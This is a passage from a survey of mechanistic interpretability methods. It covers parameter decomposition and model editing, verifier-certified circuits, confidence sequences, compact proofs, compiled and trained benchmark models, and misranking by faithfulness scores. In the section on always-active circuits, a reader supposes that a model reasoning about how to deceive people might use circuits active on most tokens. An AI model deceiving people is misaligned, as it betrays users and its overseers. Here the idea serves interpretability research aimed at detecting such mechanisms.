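The flat count is good evidence against splitting, but the low rate of multiple matches is weaker evidence because VPD's pieces match poorly even between runs of the same size. In the same comparison, per-layer transcoders trained layer by layer in the usual way were much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.81 between the closest latents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case agreement between runs would be a poor measure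 of success.

### Editing the model through its pieces

If a piece is a real mechanism, changing it should have a predictable and limited effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that responds to the eyes of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to strongly promote the letter "o", which made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces.

The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA produced the surprised faces and disrupted other text less. With 10 examples, it disrupted text near the emoticons less but the rest of the dataset more. The researchers had chosen this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the result may not be typical.

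Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the edit demonstrates that VPD identifies real computational machinery. The edit is some evidence of that, but writing a new direction into a piece shows mainly that the piece is active in the right places. It doesn't show that the piece's original output direction was correct.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a later experiment on the same decomposition that changed less of the model. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German by training a single number, the strength of one piece related to German. Training on about four tokens of German reduced the model's German predictions to chance with little damage to English. LoRA needed 32 tokens for the same result. The comparison favors the single-piece edit, because the decomposition had already used German text to find the piece.

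The side effects are more informative. The researcher had set up both methods to preserve English but had forgotten to include other languages. LoRA often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. An edit to 16 pieces, most of them labelled as being about foreign languages in general, did the same. Changing only the piece labelled as German left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, and closer inspection suggested that the piece was not purely German. The labels predicted most of the side effects, but not all of them.

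The best edit reversed the piece's sign, so that it suppressed German instead of just no longer supporting it. VPD tests only strengths between 0 and 1, so its training doesn't guarantee how a reversed piece will behave. One reader asked whether an edit based on a sparse autoencoder would have worked as well. The researcher replied that there was no obvious equivalent, because the autoencoder's directions describe activations rather than weights.

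### Circuits that are always active

VPD finds mechanisms by looking for pieces that the model needs on some tokens but not others. One reader of the work objected that the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens. For example, if a model were reasoning about how to deceive people, the circuits involved might be active much of the time after its final stages of training.

One of the researchers replied that VPD can find mechanisms that are almost always active. Attention to the previous token depends largely on one query piece important on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece important on 99.8%. Both pieces span several attention heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduces attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them strongly.

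The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. No ablation test would then favour one way of splitting them over another, as with the identity matrix in the previous section. If the circuits are inactive at different times, separating them lowers the training loss, so VPD should in theory be able to tell them apart. He did not know whether it could do so in practice for circuits that are active on a large share of tokens.

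## Proofs and certificates for circuits

A search for damaging ablations, such as the one VPD runs, can miss the worst case, whereas a proof covers every case in a stated range without trying them one by one.

Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a proposed circuit keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero. The circuit matches the network on every positive test input, but over the range from −0.2 to 0.4 their outputs differ by as much as 0.2, at x = −0.2. The circuit is therefore acceptable over the whole range if the error tolerance is 0.25, but not if it is 0.1, however many positive inputs it passes.

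Programs called neural network verifiers automate this kind of argument. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and tries either to prove that no input in the range produces that output or to find one that does. To prove that the absolute-value network never outputs more than 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, a verifier could start by bounding the output of each neuron. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, one of the two neurons outputs 0 throughout each half, and the bound falls to 1. Verifying a large network can take an enormous number of splits.

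### Circuits that provably match the model

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to search for circuits with two kinds of guarantee. Let f_G(x) be the model's output on input x, f_C(x | α) the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit has the activations α, and δ the tolerance.

- **Input robustness:** α stays fixed, for example at zero, and |f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a continuous region.
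- **Patching robustness:** the input x stays fixed, and |f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the model produces on some input in a continuous region.

Patching robustness extends resampling ablation from a few random draws to infinitely many replacements.

A verifier normally examines one network, so the researchers combine the model and the circuit into one larger network and check whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x and the model receives another input z. Extra connections then copy the model's activations for components outside the circuit into the circuit's half.

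The main search algorithm is greedy, like ACDC, but it removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee. A network with n parts needs n of these checks.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with two binary inputs and six parts to distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 output x₁, parts 4 and 5 output x₁ XOR x₂ (1 if the inputs differ, 0 if not), and part 6 always outputs 0. The network combines their outputs by XOR, so the identical parts cancel and the result is x₂.

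| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

All four examples give the right answer on every possible input, but a circuit can be provably sufficient without being the one the model uses. Flipping the output of part 1 in the full network flips the answer. The circuit made of parts 2 and 4 cannot predict this because it has no part 1. The circuit with only part 1 has the same problem, because flipping part 2 also flips the network's answer. Proving that a circuit is as small as possible does not help, since the smallest circuit leaves out the most parts.

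### What happens when a circuit grows

A greedy search can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three neurons, here called a, b and c, that each output x for inputs between 0 and 1. The network outputs a − b + c, which equals x. With zero ablation and x = 1, the results are:

| Neurons kept | Output |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 |
| a, b | 0 |
| a, c | 2 |
| b, c | 0 |
| c | 1 |

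Removing any one of the three neurons changes the output, so the search keeps them all. Neuron c alone would be enough, but it fails when a is added.

A test has circuit monotonicity if adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes the circuit fail. This differs from the monotone ablation paths in parameter decomposition, which involve turning parts down.

Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, the greedy search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller one that also passed, and let c be a part of the final circuit that is not in the smaller one. When the search considered removing c, the remaining parts would have included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity they would have passed the test, so the search would have removed c.

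They also give a condition that makes the test monotonic. The circuit must satisfy input and patching robustness together, the patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one the model could produce on a single input. In the three-neuron example, such mixtures would allow a = 1 with b = 0. The circuit with only c would then output x + 1 and fail, so it would no longer be an exception to monotonicity.

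But a and b are always equal in that network, so the mixture never occurs. Deeper networks have the same problem. The activations in one layer largely determine those in the next, so combining one layer's values on one input with the next layer's values on another usually gives a state that no single input produces. The condition therefore rarely holds exactly in a multi-layer network. The theorem about minimality depends on the condition, but a robustness certificate for a particular circuit does not.

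For monotonic tests, another algorithm searches for the smallest circuit. It collects groups of parts whose joint removal breaks the model, then finds the smallest set that includes at least one part from each group. In the earlier three-head example, where X and Y do the same job and Z does nothing, the only group that matters is X and Y together. The smallest circuit is therefore either X or Y alone, which by design leaves out the other head that does the same job.

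### Proved and sampled circuits compared

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks. Three of them classify handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and the fourth helps to steer an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to work on a batch of images, usually three, and on all slightly altered versions of them. The sampled search checked circuits only on the images themselves.

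| Network | Parts | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second. All the proved circuits were robust, as the method requires, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The gap grew with the size of the alterations. When each pixel in a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the proved ones contained an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

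The main certificate constrains only the correct class's logit. For digits, the circuit's logit for that class had to stay within 2 of the model's, but another class could still have a higher logit. In a separate test that compared the winning class with the runner-up, 73% of the sampled digit circuits were robust.

In the patching experiments, circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust in 33–63% of cases, while the proved circuits always were. On digits, the proved circuits were also smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. These results also need careful interpretation, because the replacement activations came from slight alterations of the same image and so kept most of the information about it. If the alterations shrank to nothing, the replacements would equal the original activations and an empty circuit would pass. The proved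 circuits grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons as the permitted change increased from 0.005 to 0.05, which is consistent with smaller alterations making the test easier to pass.

These guarantees rule out circuits that match the model only at the exact test images or replacement values, but not circuits that compute nearly the same output in a different way. They are also hard to extend to large models. The largest network had about 270,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. The researchers generally limited each check to 45 seconds and left undecided cases out of the robustness rates, including 31% of the CIFAR-10 patching cases.

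### Circuits that stay stable when the examples change

Circuits also vary with the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) addresses this by running an existing search algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the data, each made by deleting each example with probability p. The method includes a component in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and certifies it as outside the circuit if more than a share τ reject it. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

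The guarantee covers datasets that differ from the original by up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With the default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. A changed example has a 60% chance of being deleted before the search runs, so changing one example can lower a component's share of the runs by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59 but leave the search with little data.

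The theorem states that every certified decision stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, but the formula guarantees only that the majority stays the same. Suppose the search always selects a component unless one particular image is present. Without that image, the component's share is 100%. Adding the image lowers it to 60%, which is still a majority but well below the 95% needed for certification. Repeating the procedure with the image added would therefore drop the component.

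The method needs no verifier, so it works on much larger models. Anani and colleagues applied it to the image classifiers ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 and to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Because the repeated searches can reuse most of their calculations, certification took about 2.4 times as long as a single search. On the IOI task, the certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the uncertified circuit.

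The image results are harder to interpret. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits were right 95% of the time, the uncertified ones 83%, and the full ResNet-101 78%. On ImageNet-A, a harder set, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certification removes misleading features. But each circuit represents one class and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit biased towards answering "crocodile" would score well on crocodiles. With accuracies this far apart, the certified circuits must also disagree with the full model on most ImageNet-A images, so they explain its behaviour poorly.

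Certified stability makes it unlikely that a component entered the circuit because of one or two unusual examples. The component may still have entered because of a feature that all the examples share, such as water in every crocodile photograph. Certified stability also does not correct a consistent mistake in the search. If the search always keeps head X and drops its equivalent Y, the vote for X will be unanimous.

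### Error bounds for researchers who keep checking

When researchers test a circuit on random prompts, they often check the score as results come in and stop when it seems good enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one check, made after a planned number of tests, and each extra check increases the chance of being misled.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces these intervals with confidence sequences. With 95% probability, all the intervals in a sequence contain the true average, so a researcher can stop testing at any time. A simple construction divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible checks, giving less to later ones. After 2,000 tests, the result is accurate to within 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single planned check.

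A more efficient version checks each possible average m with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the true average is m. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so a researcher can reject any m for which the gambler does. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 units quickly against wrong values. On GPT-2 small, this method was accurate to within about 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

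The guarantee requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, and the researcher must specify in advance how to sample the inputs and interventions. The researcher may sample likely failures more often, but must then weight the scores to correct for it. A researcher who compares many circuits and reports the best must also divide the 5% error allowance among all the circuits compared.

The choice of interventions can decide the result. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a digit classifier by swapping hidden units' activations between two images and checking whether the original and simplified networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. Certifying at least 90% agreement took 64 tests with the betting method and 1,141 with the simpler one. When the chance of swapping was 50%, the best version agreed only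 68.9% of the time, below the 90% threshold.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts, restored a circuit's activations from the original prompts, and measured how much of the correct name's lead returned. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and a circuit of only three name-mover heads recovered 96.4%. Asiaee certified that each circuit recovers at least 90%, using 102 tests for the first and 110 for the second.

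Both certificates are valid, but the three-head circuit omits the steps that work out which name to copy. The restored activations already contain the results of those steps. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so it would not reveal that a circuit exaggerates the model's preference. A confidence sequence makes it unlikely that a good average came from luck or from stopping when the result looked good. Asiaee acknowledges that it cannot show whether the explanation captures the model's causal structure.

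### Proving accuracy from the weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how a model works to prove that the model is accurate. Running a model on every input of a finite task proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of the model. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof, so the paper judges an explanation by the accuracy it can prove and the amount of calculation the proof needs.

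The 151 transformers were trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, but one of the shorter proofs needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers does no more harm than copies of the most harmful one. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, for example by replacing the attention weights with a single pattern that depends on the size of each number and bounding the error this causes.

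| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Limit the attention errors more cheaply | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues call such a proof a "pessimal ablation" because it assumes that every part the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value. For proofs of a given length, the bounds were generally better for models whose attention fitted the single pattern more closely.

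The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, so invented steps cannot make a model seem more accurate than it is. They usually force the proof to allow for large errors. But a good bound does not prove that the explanation is complete. Suppose two heads each raise the correct answer's logit by 4. A proof could calculate the first head's effect and show only that the second never lowers the logit by more than 1. This would be enough to prove that the model is right, but it would treat the second head as noise even though that head contributes as much as the first.

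### Later proofs and the problem of scale

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. The method builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 in the ideal network. If the lead in the real network can be at most 3 smaller, the real network must be right on that input. If it could be 6 smaller, the proof can't show that the real network is right.

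An earlier explanation held that each neuron treats certain families of reorderings alike. Proofs based on it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. A new explanation also specified how the neurons' weights fit together, and proofs based on it guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. These proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The researchers inspected the networks with a 0% guarantee and found that many lacked the structure the new explanation described.

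Causal interventions were less revealing. Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier study's interventions on a network that the old explanation could not fit, and the effects were still in the same direction as before. They caution, however, that a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation. The old explanation correctly described individual neurons but left too much unspecified for a proof, and a better proof might have used it to establish a bound above 0%.

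*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how an MLP helps to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had described that MLP by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. Wu and colleagues interpret the MLP's neurons as approximating an integral with a sum, and report that this let them bound the model's error in linear time.

All these proofs concern tiny networks, and errors from simplification are the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying each of four attention matrices separately caused only small errors, but the worst possible combination of those errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the resulting bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up in a network.

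*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs several layers from one set of latents, and limits the error layer by layer:

new error ≤ K × previous error + error added by this layer.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an error in the first layer's input could grow by a factor of 59,049. The study trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and obtained informative bounds for single MLP layers, but its bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

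## Circuits checked against models whose mechanism is known

A proof can show that a circuit reproduces a model's outputs without showing that the model computes them the same way. To check a tool's result directly, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. They can write the weights by hand or train a model to implement a circuit they have chosen.

### Compiling a program into weights

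*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction: one changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, and the other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

Their main example is the calculation that Miller and colleagues later used to compare ablation methods, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The program marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

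1. Draw the program as a graph of instructions.
2. List every value that each variable can take.
3. Translate each instruction into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers so that each one comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the compiled example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. One MLP and one attention head perform all the computation.

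Compiled models are very different from trained transformers. In a compiled model, no two variables share dimensions, so there is no superposition. Most weights and activations are zero, so a tool could find the mechanism just by looking for nonzero weights, a method that would be useless on a trained model. Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they have only hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the tokens it selects.

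Lindner and colleagues made some models more realistic by learning a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The less important variables then overlapped, but components whose weights were all zero stayed that way.

### Training a model to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

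Their method trains the new model using interchange interventions, a technique from causal abstraction. The researchers assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the model. During training, they swap a step's value between two inputs in both the algorithm and the model, and penalise any difference between the resulting outputs.

An earlier version of this method never swapped components that had no assigned step, so those components could still affect the answer. Suppose the model should output 3x + 2, and the assigned component computes a = 3x. Two unassigned components compute b = x and c = −x, and the output is a + b + c + 2. Swapping a always has the right effect, so the model passes. But if x is 1 and b takes its value from an input where x is 5, the output rises from 5 to 9.

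Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the answer caused by swapping an unassigned component. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation data.

The weights of these models are distributed much more like those of normally trained transformers than the weights of Tracr models are. Their behavior is also more similar. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the components that the search algorithm ACDC rejected at various thresholds, in 11 randomly chosen tasks, the accuracies of these models correlated more closely with those of normally trained models than the accuracies of Tracr models did.

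The models are still unrealistic in some ways. Each performs one task and has too few features to show superposition. Its unassigned parts do nothing useful by design, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when others fail. The output of the unassigned parts must be constant across the task's inputs, but it can be nonzero. Zero ablation would remove that constant and could break a correct circuit.

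The known circuit may not be the only valid description of the model, since Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for even smaller networks. But when a tool returns a different circuit, researchers can at least compare it with the known one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark built mostly on ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the variables of an algorithm inside a model.

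The circuit track tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two main scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

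The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits perform the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their performance is from the model's, and zero is best. If f were 1.4 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.4 and CMD would be 0.4. CPR therefore gives higher scores to circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour, and only CMD measures how closely they match it.

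To test whether a method finds a model's mechanism, which neither score shows, Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench approach to train a fifth model to follow a known IOI circuit. They scored methods on this model by AUROC, the chance that a random edge from the known circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
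|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, contrasting prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The CMD columns are for the IOI task. Exact patching matched GPT-2's behaviour best but was worse than random at finding the known circuit. Switching EAP from contrasting prompts to mean ablation made it match GPT-2's behaviour much less closely but find the known circuit slightly better.

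These figures suggest that a method can be good at matching a model's behaviour without being good at finding its mechanism, but the figures come from different models, only one of which has a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and they note that exact patching still tests edges one at a time.

In their comparison, the version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs did best on average across CPR and CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition in which no method won on every measure. One method, which discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data, did especially well on CMD. The strongest entry on CPR averaged the scores of several search methods. Its score of 2.43 on GPT-2's IOI task means that its circuits gave the correct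 name a much larger lead than the full model does. Arad and colleagues list no known-circuit score for the new circuit methods, so the reported gains are only in behaviour.

The variable track has no model with a known mechanism. Researchers propose an algorithm and submit a map from the model's activations to one of the algorithm's variables. For most tasks, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps between inputs that have the effect the algorithm predicts. In the addition task, for example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, but 30 + 47 does not. Swapping the "carry" variable from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

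Distributed alignment search (DAS) performed best among the original methods, and SAE latents did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions. For the carry variable, Llama's best layer scored only 65%, and Gemma's results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have a carry variable.

In the competition, two extensions of DAS did considerably better on another task, separating facts about cities. For a city's country in Llama, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. Both extensions use non-linear functions, and Arad and colleagues warn that such functions can find variables the model does not contain, as Sutter and colleagues showed. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but neither result shows that the model uses the variable.

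### When the better score belongs to the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score can prefer the worse of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks with published circuits in ordinary language models (IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms) and ten InterpBench tasks. For each circuit S, they measured two things:

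- **Faithfulness, F(S):** the average KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit on 100 prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit by resampling, mean or zero ablation.
- **Behaviour, Q(S):** how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling, with three replacement prompts for each. In the greater-than task, Q instead counts how often the circuit completed the range with a later year.

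If B is the better circuit and W the worse one, the score misranks them when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Geng and colleagues call this reversal an objective-level recovery gap. A better search cannot close it, because even if the search finds the better circuit, it will still reject that circuit based on its score.

They first tested the score without any search algorithm. In each published or built-in circuit, they replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others. Under resampling, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the ordinary models and 0.7–16.3% in the InterpBench models. On the greater-than task, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation.

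In one InterpBench task, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, although those edited circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Resampling was much safer, and across all 14 tasks it never ranked an edited circuit above the known one when the edited circuit was at least five points worse.

### Misranking among circuits that searches found

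Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. They ran each method 30 times per task, with 100 search prompts each time, and cut every result to the size of the original circuit. This produced 1,680 circuits. The table shows how often the score misranked two different circuits from the same method and task.

| Models and method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
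|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary, EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Ordinary, ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary, Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| InterpBench, EAP | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| InterpBench, EAP-IG | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| InterpBench, ACDC | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
| InterpBench, Edge-SP | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

Many of these misrankings are close calls. Under resampling, the median loss in the ordinary models was 0.67 percentage points. For a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, a difference that could easily come from the choice of test prompts. Counting only losses of at least five points gives much lower rates:

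| Models | Misranked pairs | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary | Loss of 5 points or more | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| InterpBench | All | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| InterpBench | Loss of 5 points or more | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Some reversals may not be mistakes, because Q considers only the top answer. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% gets the answer wrong, but its KL divergence is only 0.0008. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% gets the answer right, with a divergence of 1.57. Ranking the first circuit higher is a misranking by the study's definition, even though that circuit almost matches the model's probabilities.

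Using a different score did not solve the problem. Under resampling, scores based on the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs in the ordinary models, and scores based on the difference in probability misranked 17.6%.

### How replaced signals change the ranking

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components still take input from outside the circuit. When the test replaces that input, the components may no longer work as they do in the model, and a worse circuit that depends less on outside input can score higher than a better one.

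For example, suppose a model outputs the larger of two estimates of x, for x between 0 and 1. Component P computes ReLU(x + g − 1), where g is a signal that always equals 1, so P is exactly x. Component R computes 0.7x. One candidate circuit keeps only P and the other only R, and both leave out g. Here are the outputs for x = 1, when resampling draws an input where x = 0:

| Circuit | Resampling | Zero ablation |
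|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The model outputs 1. Resampling correctly ranks P above R, but zero ablation ranks R above P because it also removes the constant signal that P depends on. The unassigned parts of InterpBench models can supply such constants, which may explain some of the severe failures under zero ablation.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the search results that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in behaviour by at least half a point. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, ranging from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%.

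In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 cases. The method worked in 49 of the 50 cases that began with resampling, so a replacement signal taken from a real prompt may still not suit the circuit.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but the success rate is hard to interpret because the researchers had many attempts at each pair, and restoring 80% of the groups makes both circuits much more like the full model. They did not run matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it made the ranking wrong.

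Geng and colleagues do not propose a replacement score. They treat restoration only as a way to diagnose the problem, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute itself. They suggest that future search methods should identify the outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the components that produce them belong in the circuit. Isolating a circuit without disturbing it remains an open problem.

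### Search, score or ablation

The search, the score and the ablation can each be at fault. On one InterpBench task, circuits from EAP agreed with the model only 26% of the time on average, while those from EAP-IG agreed every time, so EAP's failure came from its search. The edited circuits show that the score can be wrong even when no search is involved. The choice of ablation seems to matter most for serious errors. With the same circuits and the same behavioural test, changing from resampling to zero ablation raised the share of losses of five points or more from 0.7% to 9.5% in the ordinary models.

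That comparison favours resampling, because Q uses resampling. Under mean or zero ablation, a misranking partly reflects differences in results between two ways of removing components, which Miller and colleagues had already found to be common. The resampling results are therefore the clearest evidence against the score, and they show frequent small errors but few large ones.

None of these rates measures how often a circuit with a good score has the wrong mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. In their own results, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the circuit built into the model on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks. If Q measured recovery, no circuit could score higher than the built-in one.

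The comparison also let the searches select many edges. To preserve the known circuit's behaviour, the researchers kept every outgoing connection of its components, which in one task increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. Each search could then choose any 587 edges.

Other studies compare a circuit's components with earlier findings, which can also be a lenient test. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, rewarding it for keeping the circuit small and faithful. On six new tasks, the agent's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had identified. Random circuits of the same size had no faithfulness, so the choice of edges mattered. But the agent's circuits kept between 480 and 1,175 edges in a graph of 158 nodes. At that size, even a random selection of edges would probably touch most of the model's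 heads, so including the expected ones is weak evidence that the circuit uses them as the earlier studies described.

### From built models to trained ones

A tool that misses the mechanism in a small, clean model has failed a fairly easy test. Success is weaker evidence of how the tool will perform on a large model, where one component may serve many tasks and several components may do the same job. Even a failure can result from how the model was built. For example, training may leave a constant in a part of the model that was assigned no role, and zero ablation then removes that constant.

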